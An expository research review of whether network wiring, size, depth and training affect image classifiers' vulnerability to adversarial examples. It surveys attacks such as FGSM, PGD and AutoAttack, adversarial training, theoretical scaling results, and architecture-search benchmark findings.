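# Does network topology determine how vulnerable an accurate neural network is to adversarial attack?

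## The question and what a fair test of it requires

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the units it feeds. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a set of example inputs well. Clean accuracy, the usual measure of performance, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network labels correctly.

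A neural network that is accurate on clean inputs can still mislabel an input, often with high confidence, when an attacker changes it very slightly in a direction chosen to cause the error. The altered input is called an adversarial example. On photographs, the change can be too small for a person to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit the discovery of this weakness to earlier work by Szegedy and others. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still labels correctly under a stated attack of a stated size.

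Two networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can have very different robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested more than fifty published models against the same set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, two of those models scored 89.69% and 89.16% on clean images. When the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the first model classified 59.53% of images correctly and the second 0.28%.

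Comparing these two models doesn't reveal how much of the gap comes from the way a network is built, because they also differ in training, and one of them had extra training data. Separating the causes requires distinguishing topology, structure and weights. Topology, or wiring, is which units or layers feed which others, and through which operation. Structure is topology plus width (units per layer), depth (number of layers) and the type of building block, which together make up everything a designer fixes before training except the initial weights. Two networks with the same structure can end up with quite different weights.

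Nearly all the evidence concerns image classifiers, but other kinds of network are vulnerable too. In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that forecast weather, compute molecular forces and select radio beams. They found that adversarial changes to the input generally did more damage than random changes of the same size.

### Attacks, and training against them

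The attack size, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. Some studies instead limit the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

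$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here x is the input, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which training reduces and which is large when the network is wrong. The input gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. FGSM uses only the sign of each component and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

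Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny steps add up. If a unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves more. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by almost 1. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical total is about 55 times smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, scored 89% on CIFAR-10 both with and without random noise of ±0.1 per value, but 18% when the signs were set by FGSM. The calculation includes the size of the input but not the wiring, which makes input size a rival explanation for fragility.

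FGSM is a weak test. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest harmful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping any change larger than ε back to ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran both attacks on one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20.

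Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning because some testers tune PGD badly. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size and maximize different loss functions; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the loss on the worst input within the attacker's reach:

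$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, where θ is the weights and δ is the change to the input. For each batch of images, the training program computes a new attack with a few PGD steps, then updates the weights on the attacked images. This makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

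### What "topology" refers to

Researchers use the word for at least three different objects, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

Topology most often means the layout of a network's layers and operations. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) uses a repeated block of four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a convolution in one of two sizes, averaging, passing the signal on unchanged, or passing nothing on. In that paper, crafting a network's topology means choosing the six operations. Architecture search, which automatically explores a defined set of designs (the search space), usually covers layouts of this kind.

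At a finer level, topology can mean the pattern of connections between individual neurons. In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives a signal from every neuron in the previous layer, so only one pattern is possible. When some connections are missing, two networks with the same layers and the same number of connections can still differ in which neurons are connected.

An activation graph shows a trained network processing one input, with each connection weighted by the signal it carries. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that clean and adversarial inputs produce different activation graphs, a difference that can help detect attacks. But an activation graph depends on the weights and the input as well as the layout, so retraining the same design would change it. A correlation between activation graphs and fragility is therefore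 weak evidence that the design causes the fragility.

"Robustness" is also ambiguous. In work on damage tolerance, it means how much accuracy survives when engineers delete units or corrupt weights. An adversarial attack leaves the weights unchanged and searches for the worst change to the input image. A network with many redundant paths might well survive the loss of a few, but all of those paths could carry the adversarial signal to the output, so measuring damage tolerance can't replace testing on attacked inputs.

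### How a weak test misleads

PGD and FGSM both follow the input gradient. If that gradient is useless, they fail and the network looks robust when it isn't, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The warning signs it lists include a one-step attack beating a many-step one and an attack of unlimited size failing.

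Gradient masking can be an unintended result of a network's design, which makes it a particular problem when comparing structures. Athalye and colleagues note that gradients can vanish or explode in very deep computations. Croce and Hein found that the scale of a network's outputs can also cause masking. Multiplying all of a classifier's final scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same, but brings the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under a version of PGD that maximizes the usual loss, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing that model's outputs by a constant made plain PGD far more effective. Changing the depth or activation function can plausibly shift the output scale too, which would raise the measured robustness without making the network less vulnerable.

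Strong attacks can make it impossible to rank networks. At ε = 8/255, PGD drives the accuracy of most ordinarily trained networks to about zero, even though one might fail at a change of one step per colour value and another only at six. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) chose FGSM for the architecture search in *NERO-Net* because a stronger attack would probably have pushed every candidate to near zero, leaving no basis for selection. FGSM is a sensible choice for a search, but a poor one for a final verdict. It is better to use smaller attack sizes, as Jung and colleagues did by starting from 0.1/255, or to compare the networks after adversarial training.

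The choice between those remedies matters. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained the same designs that Jung and colleagues had tested after ordinary training. They compared the two orderings by rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). The correlation for robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 0.38. Some of the disagreement may be a floor effect, since the order of networks that all score near zero is mostly noise. Either way, anyone who claims that one design is more robust than another has to specify how the networks were trained.

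### Matching the networks

A comparison that isolates structure needs the same training for every network, similar clean accuracy and parameter counts, several runs with different random seeds, and strong attacks. Published results seldom meet all these conditions. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the designs common in adversarial training often don't lead the ordinary leaderboards, and that 26.5% of the robust CIFAR-10 models it covers used additional data.

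Valentim and colleagues come closer to a fair test than most, and their experiment shows why each condition is needed. They compared NSGA-Net, a design from an earlier architecture search, with NERO-Net, which their own search had evolved to resist FGSM under ordinary training. They trained each design ten times by each method. Their paper mostly reports robustness among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, but the figures below are shares of all test images, averaged over the ten runs, with attacks at 8/255.

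| | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.37 million | 26.72 million |
| Ordinary training: clean accuracy | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary training: FGSM | 37.97% | 44.76% |
| Ordinary training: PGD, 20 steps | 0% | about 0.1% |
| Adversarial training: clean accuracy | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial training: AutoAttack | about 40% | 33.96% |

Under FGSM, the evolved design, NERO-Net, leads by almost 7 points, well beyond the variation between seeds. Under PGD, the lead disappears. After adversarial training, NERO-Net falls behind, but it leads again, by about 10 points among correctly classified images, when the attack limits the overall length of the change (L2) instead of the change per value. A study that ran only one of these tests could have reported a clear winner.

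The parameter counts differ by a factor of eight, so even the FGSM result can't be attributed to wiring alone. Mądry and colleagues found that making a network bigger raises its resistance to one-step attacks, even with the same training method. They also found that small networks can collapse under adversarial training and give every image the same label. Tests of wiring can avoid this problem by comparing networks with equal parameter counts. In tests of width or depth, size is part of what is being tested, so the best a researcher can do is trade width against depth.

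A fair test must compare networks with matched clean accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same label is almost impossible to attack on the few images it gets right. Valentim and colleagues found such degenerate networks during their search and had to add a rule to penalise them.

Giving network designs "the same training" can mean using one recipe for all of them or tuning a recipe for each. Valentim and colleagues used one recipe for both of their designs and suspect, perhaps rightly, that it suited the smaller one better. Tuning a recipe for each design comes closer to what a designer wants to know, provided that each gets the same tuning effort. But researchers may tune their favourite design harder than its rivals, and identical recipes are easier to check.

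### The possible answers

If topology determined vulnerability, robust accuracy would differ between designs but barely change when a design was retrained with another method or seed. If topology had no effect, matched designs with different wiring would have the same robust accuracy, apart from noise between seeds. If topology had a partial effect, a useful answer would state how many points of robust accuracy it contributes, how many training contributes, and at what attack size.

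There are theoretical arguments on both sides. Mądry and colleagues observe that, for a fixed set of allowed changes to the input, the lowest value the adversarial training objective can reach depends entirely on the architecture, so structure limits what any training can achieve. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent any function to any desired accuracy, including robust ones, but that ordinary training does not include robustness as an objective. These points are compatible, but it is unclear whether networks of practical size, trained as they are in practice, come close to the limit set by their structure. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that it was unresolved whether fragility comes from too little data and weak network designs or is inherent in neural networks.

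Measurements are mixed too. Jung and colleagues found that mean robust accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 among 408 networks with equal parameter counts and the same ordinary training. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far test images lie from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. They conclude that the training method affects this distance much more than architecture or test accuracy does. Their main comparison covers two networks from a single family and 100 images, which is little evidence for a claim about architecture in general. Their conclusion also doesn't contradict the spread that Jung and colleagues found, because all of Jung's networks had the same training.

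## A proof that untrained networks are vulnerable whatever their wiring

The best-known claim that wiring makes no difference is from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019). The abstract of their paper, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, concludes that "vulnerability does not depend on network topology". Their proof covers only networks at initialisation, when the designer has fixed the structure and the computer has drawn random starting weights, but training hasn't begun. For a broad class of such networks, they proved that the damage a small attack can do grows with the square root of the number of input values, however the layers are arranged. They ran experiments to find out how much of this result holds after training.

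### From the input gradient to the damage

When an attacker changes an input x by a small amount δ, the loss changes by roughly the input gradient times δ, summed over all input values. If the attacker may move each value by at most ε, the best choice is the FGSM step. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. If the limit applies to the L2 norm of the change instead, the best δ points straight along the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's L2 norm. One formula covers both cases:

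$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} |L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \;\approx\; \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Here p identifies the norm that limits the attack (∞ for a limit on the change to each input value, 2 for L2), and q identifies its dual norm (1 and 2 respectively). The formula ignores curvature, so it is exact only for very small changes.

The rest of the proof estimates the size of the gradient. In the simplest case, a single unit is connected directly to all d input values, and the gradient for each value is the weight on it. Standard initialisation draws the weights with a variance of about 1/d, so that the unit's output varies about as much as its inputs do. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and the sizes of all d weights add up to about d × 1/√d = √d. An attack of size ε therefore shifts the unit's output by about ε√d.

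| Image side (pixels) | Input values d | √d | Shift at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 55 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 111 | 3.5 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 222 | 7.0 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 12 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 443 | 14 |

The adversarial shift is seven times larger for the 224-pixel images common in larger datasets than for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. If the input values have a typical size of 1, the unit's output on a clean image also has a typical size of 1, whatever d is. A random change of ±8/255 per value shifts the output by only about 0.03 at every image size.

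Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to d. They held the size of the weights fixed, but in practice the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

For attacks with an L2 limit, the √d comes from the limit, not from the gradient, whose L2 norm doesn't grow with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the limit grow as √d because the L2 norm of an attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount grows at that rate. This keeps the ratio between the strength of the image and the strength of the change constant, which seems a reasonable way to compare resolutions. If the L2 limit is held fixed across resolutions, vulnerability doesn't grow.

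### Why the number of paths cancels

The proof shows why bigger networks don't have bigger gradients, even though adding units to a deep network adds to the many routes from each input value to the output.

The proof applies to networks of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given input, a unit is on if its sum is positive and off if not. The gradient of an output with respect to one input value can then be found by multiplying the weights along each path between them whose units are all on, and adding up the products.

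He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, sets the mean of the weights into a unit with k incoming connections to zero and their variance to 2/k. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues square the sum over paths and average over random weights. The cross terms between different paths vanish because the weights are uncorrelated and average to zero. Each path contributes a factor of (2/k) × (1/2) = 1/k for every unit on it, where 1/2 is the chance that the unit is on.

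In a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, and one output, each input value has 100 × 200 = 20,000 paths to the output. Each path contributes 1/3,072 × 1/100 × 1/200, so the total is 1/3,072. With hidden layers of 1,000 and 50 units, there are 50,000 paths, each contributing 1/3,072 × 1/1,000 × 1/50. The total is still 1/3,072 because smaller weights offset the extra paths.

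The argument for irregular wiring is neater. Imagine a walker who starts at the output and moves backwards through the network, choosing one of the k incoming connections at random at each unit. The chance of taking any particular path is the product of the factors 1/k along it, which is exactly what that path contributes to the average squared gradient. The walker must end up at some input value, so the chances add up to 1:

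$$\sum_{\text{inputs } x} \;\; \sum_{\text{paths } x \to \text{output}} \;\; \prod_{\text{units on path}} \frac{1}{k} \;=\; 1$$

The squared gradient averages 1/d over the d inputs, so a typical component has size 1/√d, as for the single unit. Going from the network's outputs to the loss changes this size little. For an untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, a typical component of the loss gradient is about 0.95/√d.

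### What the cancellation depends on

The proof needs these assumptions:

- A ReLU follows every unit and is off half the time, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path visits a layer twice.
- Weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2/k.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and two weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
- For attacks with a limit per value, every input value has the same mix of k's along its paths to the output.

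Fully connected networks satisfy the last condition exactly. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, satisfy it except near the image's edges. Where the condition fails, the gradient's L2 norm stays the same, but the gradient can concentrate on a few inputs, which changes the damage. A network whose wiring ignored three quarters of a 32×32 color image would be less vulnerable, because its gradient would be spread over at most 768 values and the sum of their absolute values would be at most about √768 ≈ 28 instead of 55.

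Average pooling breaks the condition on the weights. A convolutional network can reduce an image's resolution by moving its filters in larger steps (strided convolution) or by averaging small blocks of values (average pooling). Averaging *a* values gives each a fixed weight of 1/*a*, which is smaller than the random weights of about 1/√*a* that the proof assumes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that each such layer divides the gradient by √*a*, so averaging over 2 × 2 blocks halves it. If a network reduced the image to one value per channel entirely by averaging, its gradients would no longer make it more vulnerable as the image grew.

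They tested this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks that differed only in how they reduced resolution, training 20 networks of each kind. Clean accuracies were very close, but the networks with average pooling were more robust than those with strided convolutions or max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block. The gain was smaller than predicted because the gradients of the average-pooling networks grew about tenfold during training. The operation that joins two layers is part of a network's topology, so this result contradicts a literal reading of the abstract. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that vulnerability is "almost independent of the architecture" within the range of common designs.

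### Whether trained networks follow

The assumptions about weights fail as soon as training starts, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues relied on experiments to extend the result.

They first checked that the gradient explains vulnerability in trained networks. They trained many convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD, each at several strengths. Then they measured how often a PGD attack changed the predicted label when it could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range, a little over one step out of 255. Networks with the same average gradient norm were almost equally vulnerable, however they had been trained. Other attacks changed the level of vulnerability but not this pattern. Because all the networks shared one design, the experiment doesn't show whether the gradient also tracks differences between designs.

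To test the effect of input size, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained the same eight-layer convolutional network at each size, spacing out the filters' inputs so that each filter covered the same part of the picture with the same number of weights. Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it.

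This attack was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one colour step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The experiment is a good test of the scaling law, but it is weak evidence about how much damage attacks of realistic size would do.

Copying pixels adds no information, and a network could cancel its effect by first averaging each block of copies. So the extra vulnerability comes from the solutions ordinary training finds, and a better training method might avoid it. As the strength of PGD training increased, the growth of vulnerability with √d slowed and then disappeared, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability became the same at all four input sizes. Accuracy barely fell at first, and began to suffer only when the dependence on input size had nearly gone.

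The same team repeated the experiment on about 80,000 real 256-pixel photographs in 12 classes, shrinking the images instead of enlarging them. Vulnerability again grew with image size under ordinary training. But PGD training reached better trade-offs between accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so real detail helps a network trained for robustness.

During ordinary training, gradients on the training images shrank and stopped depending on d, but gradients on test images grew and still depended on √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from its training examples, a network returns towards its untrained behaviour. On the 256-pixel images, after about 50 passes through the data, test accuracy kept improving slightly while vulnerability rose sharply, so stopping early worked as a defence.

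Only the pooling test varied the wiring, and it found a difference. The experiments support the claim that vulnerability grows with √d after training, but not that all trained designs are equally vulnerable. Two designs could both follow the √d law while one was always five times as vulnerable as the other, so the law doesn't conflict with the spread that Jung and colleagues found among designs tested on the same images. Simon-Gabriel later co-authored the adversarial training benchmark of Wu and colleagues, which compares thousands of designs directly.

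### Distance to a wrong label

The size of the gradient is an awkward measure of vulnerability, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a positive constant leaves every label the same but changes both the gradient and the damage to the loss. The distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label doesn't have this problem.

Suppose the network has one output f(x), whose sign gives the label. To flip the label, an attacker must bring f to zero, which takes a change of about |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ in L2 norm. For a linear function with random weights, the weight vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given input when the input dimension d is large, so this distance is about ‖x‖/√d. That is 1.8% of the input's length for a 32-pixel colour image and 0.26% for a 224-pixel one.

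Several proofs extended this result to random neural networks while removing restrictions on their structure. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved it for ReLU networks in which each layer is smaller than the one before, and showed that gradient descent finds the adversarial change to the input. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved it for two-layer networks with more units than inputs, and showed that one gradient step is enough to find the change. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and allowed many activation functions besides ReLU.

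Structure does matter in the version for deeper networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, showed that random networks of fixed depth are nearly linear in a large region around any input, and so are vulnerable in the same way as linear functions. In their proof, how sensitive the computation up to a given point can be depends on the narrowest layer before it. The distance bound also loosens as layers are added. When the depth grows as a power of d, adversarial examples become unlikely, but only because the network computes almost the same output for every input, which also prevents it from classifying accurately. Bartlett and colleagues say they don't know how sensitivity declines between these extremes, or whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

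### Shortcuts, depth and width

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues left out residual networks, in which a shortcut adds each block's input to its output. These networks are very common, so the gap matters. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, filled it for very wide networks. They showed that each component of the gradient of an output is a random number with mean zero and variance

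$$\frac{\omega^{L}}{d}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \;\text{(no shortcuts)}, \qquad \omega = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \;\text{(shortcuts)}$$

for ReLU networks with L layers, where σ² is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width. He initialisation sets σ² = 2. Without shortcuts ω is then 1, the depth cancels, and the variance is 1/d, as in the earlier proof. With shortcuts ω is 2, so the gradient of a ten-layer network is 2⁵ = 32 times as large.

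Shortcuts don't necessarily make an untrained network 32 times as easy to fool, because the same theorem implies that the output grows by the same factor, if we ignore the constant terms added in each layer. To first order, the distance to a wrong label is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, which is still about ‖x‖/√d. So wiring and depth strongly affect how much an attack raises the loss, but to first order they don't affect the distance to a wrong label. I'd put more weight on the distance, since it determines whether an attack succeeds.

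The same distinction helps with a result that seems to make depth protective. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile earlier proofs that disagreed about whether larger networks are more or less robust. They bounded how much a network's output changes, on average, under a small random change to the input, for fully connected networks whose weights hardly move during training. With He initialisation, their bound is

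$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

where m is the width, L the depth and o the number of outputs. As the width increases, the bound first rises, then falls, then settles at √(o/d). More depth makes it worse. But under LeCun initialisation, an older recipe with half the weight variance, the bound gains a factor of about 0.71 for each extra layer, so depth appears to help exponentially.

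The two cases have the same wiring and differ only in the scale of the starting weights. LeCun initialisation sets ω = 1/2 in Kumano and colleagues' formula, which shrinks the gradient by the same 0.71 per layer and shrinks the output along with it. The apparent benefit of depth therefore probably comes from scale, at least at initialisation. The bound also applies to random changes, which do far less harm than adversarial ones, and an upper bound needn't reflect how real networks compare.

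Shortcuts matter more clearly once adversarial training begins. Kumano and colleagues showed that adversarial training steadily shrinks the weights, and does so faster in narrower networks. Without shortcuts, ω has to stay close to 1 or the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. With shortcuts, ω can't fall below 1, so shrinking weights don't cut off the signal. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a 20-layer network without shortcuts failed to train against attacks of ε = 0.3 at a width of 256 but succeeded at 512. Under ordinary training, networks of every depth and width tested reached high accuracy. The theory holds only for the early steps of training, so it explains why some designs fail to train but not how robust the successful ones become.

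### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared neural networks with the best possible classifier for the same data, since it would make little sense to blame a network if every classifier were fragile on that data. They proved that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the input dimension.

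Gao and colleagues' simplest example has d data points, each with d random values and its own class. Any two points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates any change of up to half that distance, which is an L2 norm of about 39 for d = 3,072. They then took a linear network (one without activation functions between its layers) that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. They proved that a change whose size does not depend on d will fool this network.

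The weight vector for a class must be perpendicular to all the other d − 1 points to output 0 on them, which leaves a single direction in d dimensions. A data point has a length of about √d, but only about 1 unit of that length lies along that direction. The network has compressed d features into one, so an attacker only has to change that one.

The result holds for any number of sufficiently wide layers because a stack of linear layers always computes one linear function, and the required outputs on the d points determine that function completely. The result is therefore not strong evidence that wiring is irrelevant, since wiring could not have affected it. The nearest-point rule can also be written as a linear network that gives class i the score x_i·x − ‖x_i‖²/2, where x_i is its data point, so that the nearest point's class scores highest. The same layers with different weights and added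 constants would thus be as robust as possible. In this example, the fragility comes from requiring outputs of exactly 1 and 0, so it depends on the training target and the weights.

Gao and colleagues extended the theory to two classes with 2^d points in total, and to nonlinear networks near a single input. The nonlinear version gives a gap of about √d if the network's gradients point in random directions relative to the line between the classes. Training should at least partly align the gradients with that line, so how much real networks are compressed has to be measured.

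Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, reported results for ten networks with 12 inputs, all trained to perfect accuracy. They measured each network's compression ratio, which is 1 when the network responds to the direction that separates the classes and near 0 when it responds to an almost unrelated one. In nine networks the ratio was between 0.17 and 0.60, within 0.05 of the theory's prediction. The tenth didn't meet the condition for the prediction and was the least compressed, with a ratio of 0.78. These networks are very small, but the team reports similar results on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

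Gao and colleagues attribute fragility more to the gradient's angle than to its size, and contrast this with Simon-Gabriel's account. One advantage of the angle is that rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

### Shift invariance

The clearest theoretical case in which wiring changes the result involves shift invariance, which means giving an image the same label when its contents move sideways or up and down. Unlike fully connected networks, convolutional networks are approximately shift invariant, because they apply the same filters everywhere and pool the results.

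*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two training images, a white dot and a black dot, each on the same grey background. A fully connected network can place its boundary midway between the two images, so an attacker has to erase the dot, an L2 change of 1. A linear classifier that ignores the dot's position must treat all pixels alike, so it can use only the image's total brightness. An attacker can then cancel the white dot's contribution by darkening each of the d pixels by 1/d, a total L2 change of 1/√d. For a 32 × 32 grey image, each pixel changes by about a thousandth of the dot's brightness, and the total L2 change is about 0.03.

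Singla and colleagues proved that infinitely wide two-layer networks, one fully connected and one convolutional with final average pooling, learn exactly these two boundaries. Real trained networks came close to the same distances. So after training, as the image grows, the distance to a wrong label stays about the same for the fully connected network but shrinks as 1/√d for the convolutional one.

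They also varied the degree of invariance while holding the number of weights fixed. Their MNIST networks had one convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole 28-pixel image. With no padding around the image, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With more padding, the filters slide over more positions. As padding increased from none to full, the share of predictions unchanged by a random shift of the image rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to PGD fell. This experiment isolates the effect of wiring better than anything in Simon-Gabriel's paper, although it covers only shallow networks on an easy dataset.

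Evidence from larger networks is consistent with this but harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the older convolutional network AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network kept the same prediction for a shifted image about 30% of the time, against more than 75% for residual networks. AlexNet and the sparse network lost accuracy more slowly as attacks got stronger, but they also had lower clean accuracy and differed from the residual networks in many other respects.

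Shift invariance doesn't always make a network less robust. Singla and colleagues built a second artificial dataset in which the classes differed in their spatial frequencies, so each class already contained every shifted version of its examples. With 50 examples per class, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.27 for the convolutional network and 0.13 for the fully connected one. When randomly chosen patterns replaced the frequencies, the distance was 0.03 for the convolutional network and 0.11 for the fully connected one.

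## All 6,466 networks of one design space, trained in two ways

Singla and colleagues changed one feature of the wiring in shallow networks. A broader test needs many trained networks with the same training recipe and outer shape but different connections. Dong and Yang (2020) had already built such a collection, *NAS-Bench-201*, for research on architecture search. They trained every network in a small design space so that others could compare search methods by looking up results instead of training thousands of networks. Jung and colleagues attacked those networks. Wu and colleagues then gave the same designs adversarial training and attacked them too. The two sets of results suggest rather different views of the effect of wiring.

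### The design space

All networks in NAS-Bench-201 classify small colour images and have the same overall structure. A first convolution turns the image into 16 channels, each a grid of values. Three stages of five stacked cells follow, with 16, 32 and 64 channels respectively. Between stages, a fixed residual block halves the height and width of the grids and doubles the number of channels. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over the whole image, and a fully connected layer turns the averages into a label.

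The designs differ only in the cell, which each network repeats fifteen times. The cell has four nodes: an input, two intermediate nodes (A and B) and an output. An edge leads from each node to every later one. Each edge applies a 3×3 or a 1×1 convolution, averages each 3×3 block of values, passes the signal on unchanged, or drops it. Each node adds up the signals it receives.

Five choices on each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many of them compute the same function. For example, if all other edges are dropped, a convolution from the input to A followed by an unchanged pass from A to the output is equivalent to a convolution straight from the input to the output. Dong and Yang counted 12,751 distinct cells after merging duplicates caused by unchanged passes, and 6,466 after also merging duplicates caused by dropped edges.

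The designs differ in size as well as wiring. A 3×3 convolution has 9 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights in the first stage, 9,216 in the second and 36,864 in the third. With five cells per stage, one 3×3 edge adds about 242,000 weights. A 1×1 edge adds a ninth of that, and the other three operations add none. A network's cells can contain from zero to about 1.45 million weights in total, so comparing two arbitrary designs mixes the effects of wiring and size. Wiring also sets the effective depth, because the longest route through a cell can include zero to three convolutions.

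Dong and Yang trained every design with the same recipe, ordinary training for 200 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the best design reached a clean accuracy of 94.37%. A cell copied from ResNet, a standard hand-designed residual network, reached 93.97%, and the cell that passes the signal unchanged along every edge reached only 54.30%. Designs with the same number of parameters also differed in clean accuracy. Dong and Yang warn that a single recipe may favour some designs, and this warning also applies to all later work that uses their networks.

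### Attacks after ordinary training

Jung and colleagues took 19,398 networks, one trained copy of each design on each of three image sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and images shrunk to 16 pixels a side. They attacked each network with FGSM at eleven perturbation sizes, ten from 0.1/255 to 8/255 and one at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the image entirely. They also ran PGD, Square Attack and APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack, each at seven sizes from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

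To separate the effect of wiring from that of size, Jung and colleagues picked out the 408 distinct designs with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. These designs all have the same number of parameters and differ only in where the two convolutions sit and what the other four edges do. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy averaged over all the attacks ranged from 0.21 for the worst design to 0.40 for the best. They conclude that choosing the topology carefully could double a network's robustness.

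The 20 best designs, which all scored between 0.38 and 0.40, have a good deal in common:

- None has a convolution on the edge from the input to the output, or on the edge from the input to B.
- None drops the edge from the input to A or passes the signal along it unchanged.
- Most put one convolution after the other, with the first between the input and A and the second between A and either B or the output.

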